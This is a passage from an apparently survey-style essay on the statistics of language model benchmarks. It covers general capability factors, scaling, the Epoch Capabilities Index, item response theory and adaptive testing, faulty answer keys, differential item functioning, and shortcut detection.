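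Release date has the same effect as size. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in human testing. Krakauer warns that the trend over time inflates correlations between benchmarks, because early models score low on all of them and later models score high.

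Separating the models by period should reduce this effect. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning, but concedes that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. The last period contains only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for at least half of the variance on average, so we can conclude little from the 64%. Many scores on the older benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which left little real variation to correlate.

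### Taking model size out

Scale clearly affects scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* examined 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found that overall performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. The idea of connecting such curves to latent factors comes from Ruan and colleagues, who called the result observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from compute within one family of models, meaning models built to the same recipe in different sizes. Ruan and colleagues put a small set of capabilities in between:

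capability(m, k) = efficiency(family, k) × log(compute of m) + starting level(family, k)

score(m, b) = Σₖ [loading(b, k) × capability(m, k)]

The loadings are the same for all families, which differ only in how well they turn compute into capabilities. Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities as the first three principal components of the scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

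Within each model family, the first component rises steadily with compute, which supports interpreting it as scale. But the smaller components generally rose with compute too, so subtracting the effect of compute would also remove some mathematical and programming skill, and subtracting the first component would leave some of the effect of compute behind. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. They did not need to know GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

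To test whether the dominant factor is a proxy for model size, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters, and correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the variance) to 9.34 (49%).

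Size therefore explains some of the general factor but leaves most of it unexplained. Some of the remainder may still reflect scale, because the number of parameters doesn't measure the amount of training text. If developers train two models of the same size, but one on ten times as much text, Kearns's curves don't distinguish between them.

Kearns also built the structured capabilities model, which combines scaling laws with factor analysis. Model size helps determine each capability, as in a scaling law, and each task has its own error term, as in factor analysis, so that one task's oddities do not distort the capabilities. When the analysis left out model size and used ordinary percentage scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an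 illusion caused by model size.

The results do not support that conclusion. The combined model also puts scores on a logit scale, and Kearns reports that this change alone gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to the model barely changed the shares. All three factors also still rose with size, with R² between 0.38 and 0.55.

A prediction test gives clearer evidence. Kearns left out each task in turn, used the 80% of models that scored lowest on it to estimate how it related to the capabilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. On the logit scale, the average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with the principal components of Ruan and colleagues, and 1.16 with the combined model. Both sets of capabilities predicted the scores far better than size did, so they must contain information about the models that size does not. The combined model's advantage over the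 principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

### Comparing models with the same base

Many entries on open leaderboards are variants of a few base models, which companies train on large amounts of text and other people then fine-tune, or train further, for some purpose. A strong base model raises its variants' scores on every benchmark. This common cause, or confounder, makes benchmark scores correlate across the leaderboard even if fine-tuning for one skill does nothing for another.

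In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) compared only variants of the same base model. They identified the base of 3,360 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common bases. The main components pointed in nearly the same directions for five bases, but in different directions for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen model. A single set of factors for the whole leaderboard therefore describes some groups of models poorly. Jin and colleagues also hid scores of Qwen2.5-14B variants and reconstructed them more accurately from other variants of that base than from the full leaderboard.

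They then looked for a hierarchy, in which each capability depends on earlier ones and on an independent influence of its own:

capability(i) = Σⱼ [weight(j, i) × capability(j)] + own influence(i)

The weights may differ between bases, but the relation between capabilities and benchmark scores must be the same for all of them. This leaves fewer ways to rotate the factors, because axes that produce a hierarchy for one base usually won't produce one for another.

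A hierarchy of three capabilities fitted the data well for four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In this hierarchy, general reasoning influenced instruction following, which influenced advanced mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics had a weight of about 0.3 in the Llama models and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the Qwen models.

Correlations cannot prove such a link, so Jin and colleagues also trained several base models on roughly 500 examples from IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, and measured what else changed. The table shows scores in per cent before and after the training.

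| Base model | Instruction following | Advanced mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

The Qwen models' gains of 3 to 5 points in mathematics favour the overlap reading. Jin and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems also require a model to understand instructions and format its answer correctly, so a higher mathematics score may partly reflect better instruction following. But the Llama and Gemma models did not improve in mathematics, so the link may hold for only some base models.

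Instruction-following scores rose by 17 to 47 points in the four models, while scores on BIG-Bench Hard barely changed. In a strictly deep world, one skill could not improve that much by itself. But the models had been trained on the instruction-following test's own material, so some of the rise may reflect familiarity with the test. The experiment therefore shows that one benchmark score can rise without the others, but it does not establish that one ability can.

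General capability was also the least stable part of the hierarchy. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the factors for instruction following and mathematics stayed the same, but the first factor changed from general capability to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. The general factor across a whole leaderboard thus seems to come largely from differences between base models. Consistent with this, they also found that compute used before fine-tuning accounted for 57% of the variation in BIG-Bench Hard scores, and that fine-tuning made little difference.

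### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever the general factor represents, it is useful for comparing models that were evaluated on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the single-factor equation of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. No single benchmark separates both weak and strong models well, so Epoch AI links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that were evaluated on both.

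Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on the older one and 12% on the newer one. The logits are 0 and about −2, so the newer benchmark is about 2 units harder. If another model took only the newer benchmark and scored 50%, its capability would be about 2 units higher than the first model's. The real index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

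Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ score in its documentation and warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low value despite being very capable in its field. This is because the equation gives each model a single capability value, which is a compromise between the model's strong and weak results. Benchmarks also differ in how closely they follow the index. Epoch AI found that their rank correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat too high because each benchmark is part of the index.

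Epoch AI now also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. The 5-point difference is a residual measured in index points. It probably understates the model's particular strength in mathematics, since the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index.

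### Adding people to the scale

If capability lay on a single scale, a more capable test-taker would do better than a less capable one on every benchmark, apart from noise. People and language models don't fit this pattern. Most people solve nearly all of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, but do no better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI.

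An extension of the index from August 2026 includes groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts, and gives each test-taker four abilities:

logit(score) = Σₖ [loading(b, k) × ability(m, k)] − difficulty(b)

It also corrects for guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, but how much depends on the benchmark's loadings. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks for agents, and older question-answering tests.

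Leading models scored above every human group on the scientific scale. On questions about hazardous chemistry, for instance, the best model scored 81% and experts in the field scored 43%. This lead may reflect memory for facts from a whole discipline more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably above average adults but below experts. The human lead on the older question-answering tests means little, because nobody had run most of those tests on recent models.

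The four abilities predicted omitted scores much better than a single ability did, but the data do not show that four is the right number. Only 6% of the table's cells contained scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities. These sets matched only after the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

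The evidence that a single scale fails is stronger than the evidence for the four scales that replaced it, because the failure is visible in the raw scores. A general factor from a leaderboard describes how language models differ from one another. These models have similar designs and much the same training text, so tasks that are hard for them may not be hard for other test-takers.

### A scale without a natural unit

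According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. This means the pace of progress has roughly doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. According to the documentation, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

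*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another as long as the score and the ability broadly rise together. To show how much better, the score would have to track the ability almost exactly, as a thermometer reading tracks temperature. The index gets its equal intervals from the assumed S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Another curve might fit the scores just as well but space the models differently.

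The essay treats the exact choice of curve as a minor problem, because other reasonable curves would give much the same overall picture. A larger concern in the essay is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Suppose progress slowed down, and new benchmarks were only slightly harder than old ones but much more sensitive to small differences. Scores on each new benchmark would keep rising quickly, and progress might look steady. The slopes in the equation can reveal this, but only if the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

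Estimates of the speed of progress therefore depend heavily on an assumption that nobody has good grounds for. Residuals in percentage points, the differences between a model's actual and predicted scores, depend on it less, because stretching part of the capability scale and adjusting every benchmark's curve to match would leave the predicted scores, and so the residuals, unchanged.

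## What does item response modelling add to factor analysis?

Factor analyses of leaderboards mostly start from benchmark averages, which treat every item alike. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, instead predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. It is still a form of factor analysis, but it also estimates how precise a score is and identifies items that look useless or faulty.

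### From one parameter to several

The simplest version, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each item a single parameter, its difficulty b. The chance P that a model of ability θ passes the item depends only on the gap between the two:

logit(P) = θ − b, which means P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and analysts often set it at the average ability.

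The Rasch version assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter version drops that assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

logit(P) = a × (θ − b)

| Ability | Chance of passing, discrimination 1 | Chance of passing, discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |

Both items in the table have a difficulty of 0. A model with ability 1 passes the first item 73% of the time and the second 88%. The pass rates of the strongest and weakest of the three models differ by 46 percentage points on the first item and 76 on the second.

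Discrimination also changes how right answers add up. If the item parameters are known, the best-fitting ability is the θ for which

Σ (a × answer) = Σ (a × P)

where the sums run over the items and an answer is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the Rasch version every a is the same, so only the number of right answers counts. With two parameters, a right answer on an item with discrimination 2 counts twice as much as one on an item with discrimination 1, so two models with equal scores can have different abilities. Difficulty does not enter these weights. If two models take the same test, neither gets extra credit for solving hard items instead of equally discriminating easy ones. Difficulty matters when they take different items.

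Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, show the link with factor analysis by multiplying out the brackets in the logit, which gives a × θ plus a constant for each item. The discrimination a is then the loading, the ability θ is the position on the factor, and the constant replaces the benchmark's mean. Ho and colleagues' equation for the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same form, with whole benchmarks in place of items. For single answers, the equation also gives the amount of chance variation to expect, since a pass-or-fail result has a variance of P × (1 − P). An ordinary component analysis of single answers doesn't account for this variation.

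Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, because even a very weak model gets some of them right. The three-parameter version adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four options, c is about 0.25, and the 73% in the table becomes 80%. A fourth parameter, d, lowers the ceiling below 100% for items that even the strongest models sometimes fail.

The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities, as Epoch AI did when it added people to its index:

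logit(P) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + constant

The axes of an item response model can be rotated, just as in factor analysis. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three abilities to the answers of 5,055 models on 858 items and rotated them with varimax. Two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, dominated the second ability, which the paper calls "procedural commonsense". TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, loaded most strongly on the third, which the paper calls "misconception resistance". But the loadings largely follow the boundaries between benchmarks, so they could also reflect each benchmark's format or origin.

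Adding more abilities to the equation does not always make it more useful. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried a multidimensional version and one with a single ability shared across six benchmarks. Both worked worse than a separate one-ability equation for each benchmark. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, found little work with fully multidimensional versions.

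### How much one answer reveals

If a model is almost certain to pass an item, a pass reveals very little, because a slightly weaker model would have passed too. Statisticians measure what an answer reveals about ability by its information. Under the two-parameter version, a small rise in ability raises the chance of passing by a × P × (1 − P) per unit, and the answer's variance is P × (1 − P). Information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

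information = a² × P × (1 − P)

It is greatest at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. The informations of separate items add up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

The next table shows how many items with discrimination 1 a test needs for a standard error of 0.2.

| Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
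| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 280 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |

Item response modelling explains why nearly solved benchmarks are poor at ranking the leading models. If a model has a 99% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly, the estimate of its ability has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a model with a 50% chance on each.

Twenty-five items with a discrimination of 2 would give as much information as the 100 in the table, if the model had a 50% chance of answering each correctly. But highly discriminating items are only useful for models with ability near the item's difficulty. For a model two units above that difficulty, an item with discrimination 2 has an information of 0.07, less than the 0.10 of an item with discrimination 1. A test for a wide range of models therefore needs items at many levels of difficulty.

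### Shorter tests

A small fraction of a benchmark's items can provide most of its information. *metabench* condenses six benchmarks that together had 28,632 items. It used the answers of more than 5,000 models to find the most informative items, and kept less than 3% of them. Those items were enough to reconstruct a model's score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its overall score with an error of 0.58 points. The short version has 143 items per benchmark on average, and a random sample of that size would typically misestimate a score of 70% by 3 to 4 points.

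The abilities estimated from the short test shared a single factor, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the overall score. Most leaderboard studies also find a dominant first factor. But reconstructing a score is of limited use if the score is misleading. If leaked answers raised a model's results on the full benchmark, an accurate reconstruction will be inflated too.

Hofmann and colleagues set a harder test for their method, Fluid Benchmarking, by asking how well a model's estimated ability on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU for knowledge and reasoning. They first estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models. To evaluate a new model, the method gives it one item, estimates its ability, chooses the item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats. Strong models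 therefore soon receive harder items than weak ones. They evaluated six models on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 versions of each model saved during training.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage score | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
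| Chosen items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Weighting answers by item properties accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, the average distance between predicted and actual rank on the second benchmark. Choosing items for each model does most to reduce fluctuation, which is how much measured ability varies from one saved version to the next, relative to the total change during training. With equal numbers of items, *metabench* almost matched Fluid Benchmarking on rank error (8.7 against 8.6), but its ability estimates fluctuated far more (17.9 against 5.5).

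With 500 items, IRT improves rank error by only 0.8 over a plain percentage, so it makes little difference to the ranking when evaluators can run that many items. A low rank error is also incomplete evidence of validity, because ARC Challenge and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests and a model that handles the format well would do better on both. The item parameters also need regular updating as stronger models appear.

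Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded marks, such as summaries and translations. Their program stops testing two neighbouring models once it can rank them with enough confidence, and uses the remaining effort on close pairs. Rankings from 2% of the items had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with rankings from all the items, so about seven in eight pairs were in the same order. Estimating the item parameters takes so much work that the method saves effort overall only after about 70 evaluations. Balkır and colleagues assume that the benchmark measures a capability the user cares about. Two other papers, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the same information formula to choose safety questions.

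A short test can also yield more information if the analysis uses more than the final answers. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added the length of each model's written reasoning to an analysis of over 80 open models on four mathematics tests, two of which had only 30 questions. More able models tended to write more, so the equation treats longer reasoning as evidence of higher ability. This changed the rankings, and the new estimates predicted unseen answers better. However, a model that reaches the same answers with less writing gets a lower estimate, even though a buyer who pays by the word would prefer it.

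### Finding wrong answer keys

Item-level data can also reveal faults in the benchmark. On a sound item, the chance of passing rises with ability. If the answer key is wrong, strong models' correct answers are marked wrong, so the chance of passing falls as ability rises.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some were multiple-choice questions with factual answers. Others asked which of several replies to a request was best. Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter version to each item twice, with the ceiling d at 1 and then at 0. With d = 0 the equation becomes

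P = c × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))]

which falls from c towards zero as ability rises. They flagged an item if this falling curve fitted the answers better than the rising one.

Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. In one flagged item on business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as better was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors had carried over from older benchmarks into newer ones.

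A much simpler method did almost as well. It ranked items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong keys. Ranking items by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit gave only 72.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from knowing which models are strong, and less from the exact form of the curve.

These percentages may be unreliable because GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models. If the strong models share a mistake, they will disagree with a correct key, and the same mistake will then lead GPT-5.4 to confirm that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recognisable causes, such as automatic rules that reward a short answer over a correct one.

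The wrong keys also helped in judging models. Reward models, which developers train to predict which answer people will prefer, mostly rejected the faulty keys. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with them 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Ability can hardly explain agreement with mistakes, though it might explain an unusually high score on sound items. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on overlapping data, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

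### Assumptions that suit people better than models

IRT assumes local independence, meaning that once ability is known, passing one item gives no further information about the chance of passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. Items often come from the same source text or template, and a model that has seen one leaked item has probably seen neighbouring items too.

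Estimates look too precise when items are not independent given ability. Suppose a test has 100 items with an information of 0.25 each, made up of 20 groups of five near-copies, and a model either passes or fails all five items in a group. The standard error formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.2, but the test contains only 20 independent answers, so the true figure is about 0.45.

The usual calculations also treat test-takers as independent, which is roughly true of schoolchildren in different towns, but variants of the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. Ilić and Gignac had to discard most of their public models as near-copies, so the 5,000 models behind *metabench* may also provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent models would. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two models' answer patterns had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Takayama and Shimizu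 (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model the same question many times reduces the luck in its answers but does not create new test-takers.

A school test might have 50 items and many thousands of pupils, whereas AI benchmarks often have far more items than models. Land and Bikel's full equation has about 80,000 parameters, and the four that describe each item are estimated from at most 114 answers. Even if the abilities and the discrimination were known exactly, the difficulty of an item with discrimination 1 would have a standard error of 0.19 if all 114 models had a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and 0.31 if they all had a 90% chance. Discrimination is also estimated with error, so choosing the items with the highest estimates partly selects items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

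*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods on answers simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Using real data from 2,211 models, Qu and colleagues found that a standard program failed to reach a solution on four of six benchmarks, all with more than 1,000 items. Their own method reached a solution every time and was at least 41 times as fast as the alternatives, but a faster method does not make up for having too few models.

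Finally, IRT assumes that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu needed this assumption to combine MMLU results from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. They found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two leaderboards, so estimated ability depends partly on how the evaluators ran the test.

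### When an item is easier for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the failure of that last assumption for a particular item. An item shows it if members of one group find it easier than equally able members of another. Analysts can add a term for this:

logit(P) = a × (θ − b + δ × group)

Here group is 1 for one set of models and 0 for the other, and δ is how much easier the item is for the first set. With a = 1, b = 0 and δ = 1, a model of ability 0 passes the item 73% of the time if it is in the first set and 50% if it is in the second.

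To compare equally able models, the analyst needs anchor items that are equally hard for both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares benchmark items in English with the same items in other languages. It uses the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages as its anchors, which avoids assuming that models are equally able in every language.

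But a method that depends on anchors cannot detect an advantage that extends to all of them. If one developer's models had seen the whole benchmark and gained equally on every item, the gain would appear as higher ability, with no DIF. The same problem prevents analysts from finding a model-wide alpha. If the models had seen only half the items, the leaked items would look too easy for them when the unseen items were the anchors, and the unseen items would look too hard when the leaked items were the anchors.

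An item can show DIF and still be fair. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 items for American school tests in English and mathematics. They trained language models to predict from an item's wording whether it would favour one group of pupils, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test was supposed to cover. Likewise, geometry items may be easier for one company's models because those models are better at geometry. If so, removing the items would leave part of the intended skill untested.

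The small number of models is another obstacle. With ten models in each group and pass rates near 50%, the difference between two pass rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points, about as large as the effect in the example above. An analyst who tested 1,000 items at the usual 5% threshold would also expect about 50 false positives. Pooling many items of one type would give a clearer answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes the search for DIF between model families as still in its early stages.

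The largest differences may be between models and people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared the answers of 18 language models with those of human test-takers in reading, US history and economics. The correlations were not very strong, though they were higher in reading.

The structure of a test may not carry over either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study from August 2026, had 37 language models answer psychological questionnaires about work as if they were employees, and compared the pattern of loadings with that of real employees. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

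φ = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x and y are an item's loadings in the two groups. By convention, a value above 0.85 counts as the same structure. But φ is high for almost any two sets of positive loadings. If four items load at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and at 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in a model, the order is exactly reversed, yet φ is 0.90.

The study therefore shuffled the items to see what values would arise by chance. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models had a φ no higher than shuffling could produce, even where it passed the 0.85 threshold. These models were imitating survey respondents, so the result may not apply to tests of ability. Still, it shows that a high φ alone is weak evidence that a model's score means what the same score would mean for a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes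 further and argues that good results on human tests are not strong evidence of human-like traits.

### Rating the items before any model takes them

Factor analysis and IRT infer what a test measures from the pattern of results, much as Sharpe judged funds by their returns. ADeLe, which the ADeLe Team published in *Nature* in 2026, is closer to looking up what a fund holds. Experts defined 18 demands that a task can make, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and wrote a scale of levels for each. Rating an item on these scales gives it a profile of demands before any model attempts it. The rate at which a model's success falls as a demand rises then shows how much of that demand the model can handle.

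The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis, and to the Epoch Capabilities Index, mainly because the results depend on which models are in the table. For example, if all current models read English equally well, reading cannot appear as a factor, even though every item requires it. Demand levels stay the same when the set of models changes. They are also named from the start, so there are no axes to rotate.

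Ratings can also help predict results on an item that no model has taken, for which IRT would have no parameters. The ADeLe Team predicted whether 15 models, none newer than early 2025, would answer individual items correctly. Accuracy here is the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to an item the model passed than to one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.82 for new items from familiar tasks and 0.80 for items from unfamiliar tasks. The small drop is the more impressive result, since buyers usually want to know about new tasks. Still, the method ranked the failed item above the passed one in about one comparison in five.

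The profiles can also be used to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the demands that the benchmark's makers claimed to measure and the demands it did measure. The overlap was highest for the science benchmark SciBench, where 40% of the demands on either list were on both. Nine benchmarks, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT, had no overlap. The low overlap may partly reflect a mismatch between the makers' terms and the team's 18 categories.

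Annotators must use their judgement to decide which demands exist, where one level ends and the next begins, and what each item requires. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as the analyst checks how well they predict results. But if different lists of demands predict equally well, we cannot tell from their accuracy which list describes the models' real abilities. Demands also tend to rise together. Hard items often require both more knowledge and more reasoning, so it is difficult to tell which one caused a failure.

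*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) avoids such ratings by calculating an item's difficulty, in bits of information, from the item itself. So far this works for sequences that follow a rule, and it would be much harder for a legal question or a software task.

Educational researchers have long used a simpler kind of annotation called a Q-matrix, which records the skills each item requires. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) notes that wrong entries can distort both the item parameters and the conclusions about test-takers. It treats even the experts' table as a proposal to check against real answers, because a test-taker may solve a problem in a way the experts did not foresee. Language models have more of these unforeseen ways to solve a problem than pupils do. For example, if annotators rate a well-known puzzle as requiring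 a high level of reasoning, a model that remembers the solution will get credit for reasoning.

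## Can shortcuts and test-specific preparation be measured and removed?

Factor analysis and item response models both analyse the answers that AI models give under normal test conditions. An AI model can answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested, such as a clue in the item, an answer in its training data, or practice on that type of question. To find out how much these add to a score, evaluators have to change the test or the model and measure again.

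### Three ways a shortcut hides from factor analysis

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the item's author meant to test. Leaked answers and practice with a format can raise scores similarly. If one of these adds 10 points, the gain can appear in any of three parts of the factor equation.

| Who gains 10 points | Where the gain goes | What the analyst sees |
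|---|---|---|
| Every model, on one benchmark | the benchmark's mean | nothing |
| The same few models, on many benchmarks | a factor, often the general one | abler models |
| One model, on one benchmark | that model's residual | a special skill |

Correlations and loadings depend only on how far each score lies from the benchmark's average, so adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change them. A multiple-choice test on which every model could get half the answers right without reading the questions might therefore have the same loadings as a sound one. If only some models gain, and the same ones gain on many benchmarks, their scores rise together, which analysts usually interpret as ability.

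A second score for the same model with one condition changed helps, because the analyst can add the difference between the two scores to the factor equation as an observed factor, g.

Evaluators hide part of each item if they suspect the items contain clues to the answer, use new or altered items if they suspect leaks, and give every model the same practice if they suspect unequal preparation.

### Hiding the question or the image

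*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of shortcuts from across machine learning. One program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. A test with the same regularities as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however many items it has. They add that the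 intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so the evaluator still has to say what the test is for.

A simple way to check a multiple-choice test for shortcuts is to hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. A model that needs the question should do no better than always picking the letter that is most often correct. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than that, by up to 33 percentage points. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending for 58.5% of HellaSwag items. HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

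Memorized answer letters do not seem to explain these results. When the researchers gave the models the questions with blank or identical options, so that only a remembered letter could help, the models hardly beat the baseline. This check would miss a model that had learned the answers with the options in a different order.

Vision tests have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the visual input from six widely used benchmarks and found that four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share was highest on medical benchmarks. Such ratios overstate the problem on multiple-choice questions because they include lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions with the image and 60% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy, but only 64% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

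The effect can also change rankings. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), the text-only model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0% on the video test VideoMME without any video, higher than the 39.9% that Video-LLaVA, an older model built for video, scored with the video.

According to *MMGist* (2026), models can answer questions without seeing the visual input when the wording leaves only one plausible answer or when general knowledge is enough. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to separate these two causes. They divided each benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested every part. The improvement over the model's score before this training shows how much it can learn from patterns in the text.

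| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training | Gain (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
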